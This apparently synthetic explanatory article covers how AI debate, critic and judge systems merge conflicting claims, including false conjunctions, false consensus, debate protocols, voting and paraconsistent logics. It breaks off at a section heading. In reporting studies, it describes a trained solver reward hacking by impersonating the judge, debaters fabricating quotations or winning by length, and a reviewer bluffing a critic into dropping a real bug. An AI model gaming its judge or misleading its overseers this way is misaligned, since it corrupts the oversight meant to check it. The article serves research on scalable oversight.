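# Combining contradictory claims from several AI debaters or critics without asserting a conjunction nobody supports

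## How can several consistent AI critics produce a conclusion that none of them holds?

AI developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models. A typical system gives the same question, document or piece of code to several models and combines their responses into one verdict. The models often disagree, and even when each model is consistent with itself, combining their claims carelessly can produce a verdict that contradicts itself, or one that is coherent but states something no model put forward. Logicians studied the same problem long before language models existed, in discussions between people and in databases that draw on several sources.

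### Debaters, critics, judges and panels

A *debater* is a model that argues for one answer to a question, usually against a second model that argues for another. A *judge*, which may be a person or a model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) credits the scheme to work by Irving and colleagues in 2018. People may be unable to evaluate a system that matches or exceeds them on most tasks, so they have a second, equally capable system scrutinise it. The effect of debate depends heavily on the judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In some systems called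 debate, there is no judge, and the models discuss in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this design from judge-mediated debate.

A *critic* examines a piece of work and lists its faults, most familiarly in code review. According to Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic responded with a team of AI agents that searches each proposed change for bugs, and the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Using several critics also helps because a model that reviews the same code twice may flag different faults. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that merging several independent reviews improves defect detection, enough that repeated runs of a small model can match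 one run of a larger, more expensive one.

A *panel* is any group of judges or critics whose outputs contribute to one verdict. A *speaker* is any debater, critic or judge.

### Claims, positions and two rules of logic

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. A model's *position* is the set of claims it asserts about a question, where "asserts" means only that the claim appears in the model's output. A position is *consistent* if all its claims could be true at once.

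*Adjunction* is the rule that lets one infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately. The rule seems obvious when one speaker asserts both claims, but it matters here because it applies regardless of who asserted each one.

*Explosion* is the classical rule that a contradiction implies every statement. The proof takes three lines, with s standing for any statement at all, say "the moon is made of glass":

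1. Both p and not-p are among the claims.
2. From p, infer "p or s", since an "or" statement needs only one true part.
3. From "p or s" and not-p, infer s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), revised in 2026, traces this argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century. It also describes the case closest to AI panels, a computer that stores information from many sources and draws inferences from it. A hidden contradiction in that information can produce spurious answers to unrelated queries, and no general algorithm will find every such contradiction in advance.

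Explosion is mainly a danger when the collected claims go into a theorem prover or another rule-based program. A language model writing a summary does not work through logical consequences in this way, so it will not start reporting arbitrary claims because two critics disagree. Adjunction can happen without such a program, because a reader can join two speakers' claims when they appear side by side in one paragraph without the speakers' names.

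### Three critics and one patch

Suppose three critics review a software patch. Three claims are at issue:

- p: an attacker can control the input.
- q: the length check can be bypassed.
- r: the patch is exploitable.

An attacker needs both a way in and a check that fails, so all three critics agree that r holds exactly when p and q both do. Their positions are as follows.

| | p: attacker controls input | q: check can be bypassed | r: exploitable |
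|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | yes | yes | yes |
| Critic B | yes | no | no |
| Critic C | no | yes | no |

Every row is consistent. B claims that outsiders can send any input, but the length check stops anything harmful. C claims that the length check is flawed, but only trusted software supplies the input. Both rate the patch safe, for different reasons.

Suppose a system collects the warnings from B and C but leaves out the reassurances. It takes p from B and q from C, and adjunction gives "p and q". The rule that everybody accepts then gives r, so the system reports an exploit in its summary, even though B and C both deny that there is one.

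A consistency check on the pooled warnings would find no problem, because p and q are compatible. B's not-q contradicts q, and C's not-p contradicts p, but the collection step discarded both denials. If the system had kept them, the pool would contain contradictions, and a classical reasoner could derive anything from it. Discarding the denials removed those contradictions but also made the unsupported conclusion look unproblematic.

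Real review tools also collect reports of problems without recording what each agent judged sound. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes agents that each look for a different class of issue. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the findings and posts them on the relevant lines of code. It posts a short confirmation only if it finds no issues at all, so an agent that inspected the length check and judged it sound would leave no comment. The pipeline in *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) has one model list possible issues and a second model score each from 0 to 10, so p and q could both score well without being compared. Anthropic's tool also tests findings against the actual behaviour of the code, a safeguard missing from the patch example that might well expose a mistaken q. The example shows where the error can enter such a pipeline but gives no evidence of how often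 it does.

With critic A on the panel, a summary may report "p and q" as A's view, but it may not count B and C as corroboration. Two critics accept p and two accept q, but only A accepts both. This is also why majority voting on each claim separately can yield an inconsistent verdict from consistent voters, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes.

A joint claim that no speaker holds can still be true. If B traced the input path carefully but only glanced at the length check, and C did the reverse, p and q may both be true. In that case the patch is exploitable, and joining the two warnings reveals a flaw that B and C each missed. A system that never joined claims from different speakers would lose such discoveries. The word "false" in *false conjunction* means that the system has combined separately made claims into a joint claim that no speaker's position supports,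 whether or not that claim is true. The system can usefully offer the hypothesis "If B is right about the input and C is right about the check, the patch is exploitable," which an engineer can test, but it would misreport B and C if it said "The reviewers found an exploitable flaw."

### Why checking each part separately does not catch it

A system could ask the model for its summary several times and treat any difference between the versions as a warning sign. That fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of signal on hallucinations, a model's false or fabricated statements. In a set of ambiguous questions, all the repeated answers agreed in meaning for 39% of those that produced a hallucination. On synthetic financial texts with easily confused entities, the figure was 99%.

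A more natural safeguard is to check each part of the summary against the record. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) states the usual standard precisely. A claim c, broken into constraints c₁, …, cₙ, is accepted if and only if, for every cᵢ, some subset Sᵢ of the evidence implies cᵢ. The subsets need not be the same. If the evidence is the reports of B and C, the rule accepts "p and q" because B's report implies p and C's report implies q. It does not require checking whether B's report also implies not-q. This is harmless when the evidence is consistent. The paper's tests were built from single clinical reports, tables and charts, so the problem comes from applying the standard to speakers who conflict.

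Checking whether the debate record supports a summary one sentence at a time leaves the same gap. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (Masłowski and Chudziak, 2026) scores a debate summary by the proportion of its sentences that the debate record entails, and blocks publication below 0.95. The summary "An attacker can control the input. The length check can be bypassed." would score two out of two, as long as the checking model compares each sentence only with the passage that supports it.

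Actual models fall short of the standard. Liu and colleagues gave eight commercial models claims in which the evidence supported the most prominent part but contradicted a less prominent part. Every model rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones. The gap was small for some models (GPT-5.4 went from 92.5% correct to 87.7% on charts) and large for others (Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 87.3% to 60.6%). Giving the models the relevant facts one at a time did not consistently help. Explaining how the facts fit together helped on all three kinds of material, so the models mainly had trouble combining the facts.

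### Contradiction, false conjunction and false consensus

A verdict can contain three different errors, and fixing one can cause another. A contradiction asserts both p and not-p, which is easy to spot. A false conjunction, such as "p and q" built from B and C, may be consistent. A *false consensus* reports one side as settled where the speakers or the evidence conflict. For example, "the patch is not exploitable" is a false consensus if the verdict doesn't mention A, and so is "an attacker can control the input" if it doesn't mention C.

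Even a true report of agreement can mislead if it leaves out the reasons. B and C agree that the patch is safe, but if B is right, only the length check protects the program, and if C is right, only the trusted source of the input does. A developer who reads only that the patch is safe could later remove whichever safeguard the program depends on.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false consensus" differently, to mean that several agents have actually come to agree on the same wrong conclusion. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which ten AI reviewers unanimously confirmed a nonexistent weakness in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A fresh instance found the error by compiling the software and running a test. A faithful summary of the ten reviews would still have been wrong, and no rule for combining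 their claims could have corrected it.

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) paired an AI code reviewer with an AI critic of the review. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied with a confident rebuttal that cited no code, the critic gave way, and the bug was left out of the final review. This case is borderline because the two did agree by the end, but it still counts as false consensus in the sense used here because the evidence conflicted with their verdict.

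### Why always picking a side does not help

A system can avoid both contradiction and false conjunction by adopting one critic's whole position. The verdict is then consistent, because each critic is, and the chosen critic holds every joint claim in it. But the three critics disagree on each of p, q and r, so whichever position the system adopts, it will report three disputed claims as settled. Any rule that must answer yes or no to each question, and cannot say that the answer is disputed, will also hide the disagreement, even if its verdicts are always consistent.

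An experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests what influences a model when it has to choose between conflicting arguments. A moderator model read the arguments of a group of agents and had to pick plan A or plan B each round. The majority opposed a technically correct minority. Some of the moderator's outputs favoured the majority in every case, even where its instructions leaned the other way. In another condition, 97.5% of the outputs followed the leaning in the instructions, against the majority. Head counts and prompt wording both affected the choice, and a reader who sees only "A" or "B" cannot tell which was responsible.

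Free text gives a model more room, but pressure to settle the question has a similar effect. Masłowski and Chudziak simulated a crisis committee with a fixed budget and fed it conflicting data. They prompted the summarising model to find a consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none. The record supported only 28.8% of the sentences in its first drafts under high conflict and 18.3% under low conflict, so disagreement cannot be the whole explanation. A language model also checked the sentences against the record, which the researchers warn makes the measure partly circular.

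Compromising between critics can also produce a conclusion that none of them holds. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that when human reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper, language models asked to reconcile them often write a diluted compromise instead of a defensible position. The problem is easier to see with numbers. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, describes a battle for which one source gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500. Neither source supports the average, 8,250.

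### What a good verdict has to do

First, the verdict has to attribute each claim and each denial to the speakers who made it, since losing two denials was enough to produce the phantom exploit. Prompting can help. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, a prompt that told the model to preserve conflict produced summaries that did well on both source attribution and conflict preservation.

Attribution alone could produce a long list of who said what, or only the summary "the reviewers disagree", which is accurate about the patch but omits most of what the critics found. All three accept that r depends on p and q together. They also accept "p or q", because A asserts both and B and C assert one each. The panel is therefore unanimous that at least one of the two safeguards has failed, and this conclusion doesn't require combining claims from different critics. Losing this kind of information can lead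 to wrong judgments. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested discussion among several agents on cases that a model had answered correctly when given all the facts. Facts were lost during the discussion, and the final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of the cases.

Somebody must also decide whether to merge the patch, often before the disagreement is over. The verdict can state a decision and leave the question open, as long as it keeps the two separate. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) attaches a minority report to any forced decision, along with conditions for reopening it. Readers may accept an open account of disagreement more easily than designers expect. In Masłowski and Chudziak's deadlocked scenario, 33 participants rated their trust in an explicit report of the conflict at an average of 3.27 out of 5, against 2.45 for the smooth compromise. However, most of them were students or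 graduates, and none was making a decision under real pressure.

The following short verdict on the patch could be adequate. A and B think an attacker can control the input, and C does not. A and C think the length check can be bypassed, and B does not. Only A thinks both, so only A considers the patch exploitable, but all three think at least one safeguard has failed. The next step is to hold the patch and test the length check. If the check cannot be bypassed, the patch is not exploitable under the rule all three critics accept, whoever is right about the input.

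## How do present debate and critic systems turn conflicting claims into one verdict?

Few systems return a verdict as detailed as the one on the patch. Most return a winner, a majority answer, a list of faults, a paragraph or a score. Each design uses a different inference to get from what the speakers asserted to what the system reports.

### Two-sided debate

In the debate scheme of Irving, Christiano and Amodei, the system outputs the answer of whichever debater the judge picks. In effect, it treats X as true because the judge found the case for X more convincing.

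Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on a version of this game. The model plays both "Alice", who solves a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model then makes eight separate rulings on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

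The judge rules only on the final answer, so a win establishes little about the rest of the exchange. Alice can win with a faulty derivation that happens to reach the right number, and Bob can win with an invented objection if the answer is wrong for some other reason. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob routinely fabricated quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them.

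A win is therefore evidence for one claim, and that evidence is only as reliable as the judge. Suppose critic B debates critic A about whether the patch is exploitable, and B wins. The judge has ruled that the patch is not exploitable. The ruling does not establish B's reason, that the length check works, because the patch would also be safe if C were right that only trusted software supplies the input. A system that records "the length check works" as a finding goes beyond the ruling.

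A ruling can create false consensus, because a judge split six to two still names a winner. Kenton and colleagues kept the split in the reward, but a user who sees only the winning answer does not know about it. The judge can then create a false conjunction by combining points from different debaters to explain the ruling.

### When debate improves the ruling

Whether the inference from "convincing" to "true" is a good one depends on the judge, and three experiments from 2026 measured how good.

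A judge that supplies a reward signal has to tell a stronger model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a critic helps with this, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles. In the baseline, called consultancy, the model that produced the answer argues for it unopposed. The score, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of the 14.0-point gains shrank to 7.3 under a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no effect.

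Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. One judge that did not benefit was gpt-oss-20B. Of its correct verdicts that were reviewed, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's disagreement, in effect treating the critic's claim as established. Both conditions failed together, and five pairs are too few to show which matters more. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit beyond that of one independent critique.

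Training debaters adds a difficulty because they adapt to the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert text impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak for longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. But the critic's benefit depended on a word limit. In early runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments.

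In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people gained more from debate than most of the model judges did. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 disputes about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but changed little (51.3% to 48.8%) when a single adviser argued for one answer. Starting accuracy was low because, by design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Of five proprietary models judging without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already. The researchers wrote the disputed statements themselves and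 did not have domain experts verify them.

### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

In these experiments the judge has to weigh a whole exchange. Theoretical work on debate asks much less of the judge. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it comes down to one claim that a person can check directly. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a protocol that works as follows:

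1. Alice breaks the claim x into sub-claims y₁, …, y_q and states whether each is true.
2. A simple rule that everybody accepted beforehand, the *aggregator*, computes the answer for x from the answers to the sub-claims. "x holds if all the sub-claims hold" is one such rule, and "x holds if most of them do" is another.
3. Bob either objects that the result is too sensitive to small errors or picks one sub-claim to dispute.
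4. That sub-claim becomes the new x. After d rounds, a human judges the one that remains.

This avoids pooling because Alice makes every sub-claim, so their conjunction is part of one speaker's position. Bob only chooses what to examine. In the patch example, critic A asserts p and q, the aggregator requires both to hold, and an opponent who trusts the length check picks q. The judge then has to test only the length check.

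A debater may not know which of an opponent's sub-claims to challenge. A dishonest debater can sometimes produce a long argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent cannot find, which is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The prover-estimator protocol (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this by having the opponent estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of pointing to the false one. It works for problems with a stable decomposition, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims do not overturn the answer. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the strategy that beats a dishonest debater may depend on what that debater does.

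Li and colleagues cover the same class of problems with a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Their example shows why Bob no longer has to know where the flaw is. Suppose x is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says two thirds do. If x is false, at most half do, so Alice has misreported at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds Alice cited and finds a misreported one with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

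The inverse of that probability, 4, is the *fractional block sensitivity* of Alice's decomposition, written ρ. If ρ is at most 4 in every round, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4ᵈ over d rounds. For three rounds that is 1/64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements. The paper also proves that, up to constant factors, no protocol can do better if it can use human judgement only to obtain rulings.

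Bob's right to object covers cases where sampling fails. If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support x, a single error reverses the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. He can point this out and win. A conjunction of 99 claims is more fragile, with a sensitivity of 99, because any one false claim makes it false. The protocol therefore lets Bob object to a long conjunction even when one speaker asserts all of it.

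If Bob wins because the human rejects the sub-claim he picked, Alice has misreported that sub-claim, but x may still be true, since one bad paper need not overturn a two-thirds majority. If Alice survives many repetitions, that supports x, but a few sub-claims may still be false because the sampling could easily miss them. The theorems assume that people can easily check that each decomposition is valid, and they take the human's final ruling as given.

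### Discussion followed by a vote

In debates decided by vote rather than by a judge, each model reads the others' answers and revises its own. The system then concludes X if most of the models now say X. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of multi-agent debate and concluded that the field had settled on voting by convention, without systematic comparison.

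A vote on one multiple-choice question yields only one claim, so it cannot produce a conjunction that nobody supports. It can still easily create a false consensus, because the result can hide a three-to-two split and the other debaters may have talked the dissenters out of their view before the vote.

When an answer has several parts, voting on each part separately can also produce a combined answer that nobody proposed. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles in which models must work out which players always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. The models vote on each player separately. If three models are each wrong about a different player and right about the rest, the vote gives a correct solution that none of them proposed. With a different pattern of errors, the vote could produce a wrong solution that none of them proposed, or one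 that breaks the puzzle's rules.

Does the discussion add anything to the vote? Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two on seven benchmarks with five copies of a small model:

| Model | One copy alone | Vote on first answers | Best result after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, which they tried on two of the benchmarks, the two methods came out about equal.

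They also offer a theorem. Suppose a model spreads a total weight A over the possible answers and puts a share p of it on the right one. It reads n answers from its peers, each right with average probability p, and adds one unit of weight to whatever each peer chose. Its expected share on the right answer is now

(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p,

exactly what it was before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is a *martingale*, and in this model discussion moves beliefs around without improving them on average. The crux is the assumption that a peer's answer adds one unit whatever argument comes with it. The case for debate is that good arguments should count for more than bad ones, and the theorem leaves that possibility out. The measurements fit the theorem all the same, since the average accuracy of the five copies stayed nearly flat from round to round.

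Debate can make a vote less accurate even if individual accuracy does not change. On arithmetic, a single Qwen copy was right 81.4% of the time, and a vote on the first answers was right 99% of the time because the copies made different mistakes. After two rounds in which every copy saw all the others' answers, the vote was right only 76% of the time, probably because the copies had converged and counting five of them was little better than asking one. In an artificial variant that locked in any correct answer as soon as a copy gave it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0% to 68.3%, because the copies had been finding right answers and then abandoning them.

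Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found similar losses in teams drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Discussion lowered the vote's accuracy on common-sense questions for all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8 points. Accuracy also fell for seven of the ten teams on a broad test of knowledge, but for only four on school mathematics. Some of these differences are no larger than the sampling error. The prompt told each model to use the others' reasoning as additional advice, which may have encouraged it to adopt their answers.

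Wu and colleagues got the opposite result on their logic puzzles. The models' vote was completely right on 17.3% of the four-player puzzles before discussion and 69.3% afterwards. For eight-player puzzles, it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. These puzzles suit discussion unusually well, because the models take one player at a time and can test each argument against the other players' statements. The improvement depended on how well the models could do this. When most of the team was wrong, two of the stronger models ended up with the right answer 34.4% and 30.0% of the time, and one of the weaker ones 3.6%. All three studies used small models that are now well behind the best, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. However, in the panel experiments below, stronger models also give up right answers under pressure from a majority.

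### A merged list of criticisms

Code-review tools of the kind described earlier usually use neither a ruling nor a vote. They treat a fault as real if at least one critic reported it, perhaps after a filter, and leave the reader to combine the findings. False conjunctions arise when the reader combines them, as with p and q in the patch. The list also creates a false consensus because it omits the critics' reassurances.

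Removing duplicates can also overstate agreement. Suppose one critic says that a negative number gets past the length check, and another says that a very large number does. A tool might merge these into "the length check can be bypassed (two critics)", even though each critic described a different bypass. If a test then rules out negative numbers, readers of the merged entry can't tell that it has lost one of its two supporting claims.

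A list's usefulness also depends heavily on why the critics object. Bob was rewarded only for convincing the judge that Alice was wrong, and learned to concede rarely and to quibble over the wording of problems, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Critics trained this way would list objections whether or not the work was faulty.

### A written synthesis

A model that reads every response and writes one answer follows no fixed rule of inference. It may take the majority view, adopt the best-argued position or combine several, and the answer seldom shows which it did. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) replaces part of this process with an explicit procedure called a *consensus graph*. The procedure samples five responses from one model and aligns them word by word, using an algorithm biologists developed to compare protein sequences. Where the wording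 differs, a second model groups passages that mean the same thing. The procedure then joins the passages that appear in at least a chosen fraction τ of the responses, and the second model repairs the grammar.

The method follows an explicit rule that a passage goes into the final text if enough responses contain it. This rule can create a conjunction that no response supports. With τ = 0.3 and five responses, a passage must appear in at least two. If one passage comes from the first and second responses and another from the third and fourth, the final text asserts both, although no response did. This may do little harm in a biography, where most facts are independent. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the method may not suit mathematical reasoning, where each step depends on earlier ones. For mathematical reasoning, they treat each response as a complete draft, look for errors where the drafts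 diverge, and discard the drafts that seem to contain one.

In the free-form alternative, a model writes the consensus of the five responses. On questions with a false premise, which a model should decline to answer, Qwen2.5-72B answered 25% on average in its individual responses, but the share answered rose to 33% in the written consensus. The synthesis had turned some refusals into answers, a measurable form of false consensus. With the consensus graph at τ = 0.5, the share was only 11%. Free-form synthesis did much better on requests for references supporting a false claim, where it cut the share answered from 76% to 33%, but the graph cut it to 11%.

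### A panel of judges

A panel gives several judges the same material and combines their rulings. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes one such panel, ChatEval, which assigns its judges different personas and has them discuss the answer. One judge may focus on factual accuracy and another on relevance. On open-ended questions and dialogue, this improved the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10–16% over a single model.

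Dividing the work like this can produce a false conjunction. Suppose an answer is ambiguous, and the first judge finds it accurate on one reading while the second finds it relevant on another. The combined verdict "accurate and relevant" may then be true on neither reading, and no judge has asserted it.

Some panels avoid a verdict that no member supports by letting one member decide. In the set-up that *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tests, a critic debates with a judge, and the judge's last opinion becomes the verdict. This leaves out the critic's dissent, though that dissent is weak evidence of a real conflict because the prompt encourages the critic to disagree.

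*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that voting was the best way to combine human judges' verdicts. When it grouped the judges and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When it weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

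In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, each prompted to hold a true or false belief, neither kind of voting improved accuracy significantly, and expanding the panel from three judges to seven did not help. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which most judges held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. However, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas. In the three-copy panels, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time in open discussion and 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree. Requiring agreement can therefore produce a unanimous verdict from judges who would otherwise still disagree.

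## Is it enough to use a logic that tolerates contradictions?

The pooled record of a debate or review often contains a contradiction. Reasoning from it with a *paraconsistent logic*, meaning any logic without explosion, does not by itself prevent a false conjunction. Explosion and adjunction are separate rules, and several of the best-known paraconsistent logics drop explosion but keep adjunction, so they still join claims from different speakers. Others restrict adjunction, including Jaśkowski's discussive logic and methods that reason from maximal consistent subsets of the claims.

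### Belnap's computer

The logician Nuel Belnap built a paraconsistent logic for a computer that answers questions from what several sources have told it. In *How a Computer Should Think*, first published in 1977, Belnap (2019) recommends this logic as a practical tool of inference. The computer marks a simple claim "told true" if at least one source has asserted it and "told false" if at least one source has denied it, so each claim has one of four values: told true only, told false only, both or neither.

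The sources speak only about simple claims. For compound claims, the computer works out the marks itself:

- "Not X" is told true if X is told false, and told false if X is told true.
- "X and Y" is told true if X and Y are both told true, and told false if at least one of them is told false.
- "X or Y" is told true if at least one of X and Y is told true, and told false if both are told false.

The resulting logic is *first-degree entailment*, in which an argument is valid if its conclusion is told true whenever all its premises are. Explosion fails this test. Suppose p is told both true and false, and an unrelated claim s is told only false. Then "p or s" and not-p are both told true, but s is not told true, so the last step in the proof of explosion is invalid. Adjunction passes because the clause for "and" guarantees it.

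### Critics B and C on Belnap's clauses

Critic B asserts that an attacker can control the input (p) and denies that the length check can be bypassed (q). Critic C denies p and asserts q. With only these two critics, the computer's record looks like this:

| Claim | Told true? | Told false? | What the critics hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes, by B | yes, by C | they disagree |
| q | yes, by C | yes, by B | they disagree |
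| p and q | yes, by calculation | yes, by calculation | both deny it |
| p or q | yes, by calculation | yes, by calculation | both accept it |

The computer marks "p and q" as told true, although neither critic said it. It combines p from B with q from C, as careless pooling does.

The last row contains the same mistake in reverse. The computer marks "p or q" as told false by combining C's denial of p with B's denial of q. Together, the two denials mean that both safeguards hold, which neither critic believes. B and C agree that "p and q" is false and that "p or q" is true, but the computer records both points of agreement as conflicts.

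Adding critic A, who asserts p and q together, changes none of the marks on these four claims, so we cannot tell from the marks whether any critic holds the joint claim.

Letting the critics report on compound claims directly would not help. *Processing Information from a Set of Sources*, by Avron, Ben-Naim and Konikowska, extends Belnap's model in this way, so B and C could tell the computer that "p and q" is false. But the model still requires the computer to mark "X and Y" as told true whenever it marks both X and Y as told true, so "p and q" would keep that mark even though no critic supports it.

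### Stricter rules for accepting a claim

A more cautious computer could act only on claims that are told true and not told false, a policy that Avron and colleagues call strong semantics. It would not act on "p and q", which is told both true and false, but it would also ignore "p or q", which B and C both accept.

This protection works only if the system records the denials. In the phantom exploit, the system had dropped them, so p and q were each told true only. "p and q" is then told true only as well, and the strict policy accepts it. The policy also accepts it if B never looked at the length check and C never looked at the input path. In that case there is no contradiction, so a logic that tolerates contradictions does not block the conjunction.

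An even stricter rule is to record a simple claim only if every source asserts it. This prevents false conjunctions, because if every source asserts p and every source asserts q, each source holds both. Avron and colleagues show that the rule leads to Kleene's three-valued logic, whose values are true, false and neither. In the patch example, B and C disagree about p and about q, so both claims get the value "neither", and so does "p or q". The system would then report nothing about the patch, even though two critics had found plenty to report.

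### LP and the loss of modus ponens

Graham Priest's *Logic of Paradox*, or LP, has three truth values: true only, false only, and both. *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2019) describes LP as the special case of Belnap's logic in which every simple claim gets a verdict from at least one source. B and C both give verdicts on p and q, so their case meets this condition.

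LP ranks its values from lowest to highest as false, both, true. "X and Y" takes the lower of the two values, and "X or Y" takes the higher. A claim holds if its value is either true or both. Since p and q each have the value both, "p and q" also has that value and holds.

LP also loses *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring Y from X and "if X then Y". In LP, "if X then Y" means "not-X or Y". Suppose X is both true and false, and Y is only false. Then not-X is also both true and false, and so is "not-X or Y". X and the conditional therefore hold, but Y does not.

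Both critics deny that the patch is exploitable (r), so r is false only. In LP, "p and q" holds, and so does "if p and q, then r", but r does not follow. LP therefore allows the joint claim that nobody supports but blocks the inference from it to r. This is a poor safeguard, because any engineer would draw that conclusion anyway. It is also far too broad, because modus ponens is invalid throughout LP, so a reasoner confined to LP cannot rely on it even for claims that no critic disputes.

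The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can add to LP a different conditional for which modus ponens is valid. If the critics' agreed rule uses that conditional, r follows from "p and q", and the phantom exploit returns, though now marked as disputed.

### Does it matter, if the values only record information?

Defenders of these logics can reply that the objection rests on a misreading of the values. Belnap intended "both" to describe the information the computer has received, so nobody has to believe that a claim is really true and false at once. Assigning "both" to "p and q" means that the information about it conflicts. The conflict stays visible, unlike in a majority vote that hides dissent, and no unrelated conclusions follow from it.

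That is a good defence of the values for p and q, because B told the computer p and C told it q. It does not work for "p and q", because nobody told the computer that. "Told true" is therefore wrong as a record of the information the computer received.

Ciucci and Dubois trace the trouble to adjunction, which is valid if all the information comes from one source, but not in general if it comes from several. They therefore check what each source's whole position implies before combining anything. By this method, "p or q" is supported, but "p and q" is rejected because B's and C's positions each imply that it is false.

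A worked example in their paper has three sources, which make the following claims (with the letters changed here):

- Source 1: "x or z", and not-y.
- Source 2: not-x, and y and z are either both true or both false.
- Source 3: x and y.

No source implies the claim "x and not-y", and the second and third sources each imply that it is false, so Ciucci and Dubois count it as rejected. Under Belnap's clauses, the claim would be marked as told true, because the third source implies x and the first implies not-y.

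The value "both" also doesn't show whether two sources disagree or one source contradicts itself. Sedlár and Majer (2019), in *Modelling sources of inconsistent information in paraconsistent modal logic*, give the example of a woman who holds contradictory beliefs about a politician, one from a friend and the other from a newspaper article. If the friend also wrote the article, a single source has contradicted itself. The distinction matters for a panel because a disagreement between two critics is a reason to test the disputed claim, while a critic that contradicts itself may only need to be run again. Sedlár and Majer's logic represents the sources explicitly and allows one source to back p and another to back q without any source backing "p and q".

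Adding more truth values does not have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* points out that Belnap's four values suit a single computer whose sources say only "true" or "false". If several such computers report to a central one, as several panels might report to a final judge, the central computer needs sixteen values to record every combination of reports, such as "true only" from one and "both" from another. A further level needs 65,536. The logic remains first-degree entailment at every level, so adjunction remains valid.

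### Restoring classical inference where there is no conflict

Giving up modus ponens everywhere is a large loss when there are only a few contradictions. Two families of logics are designed to limit that loss to the claims that conflict.

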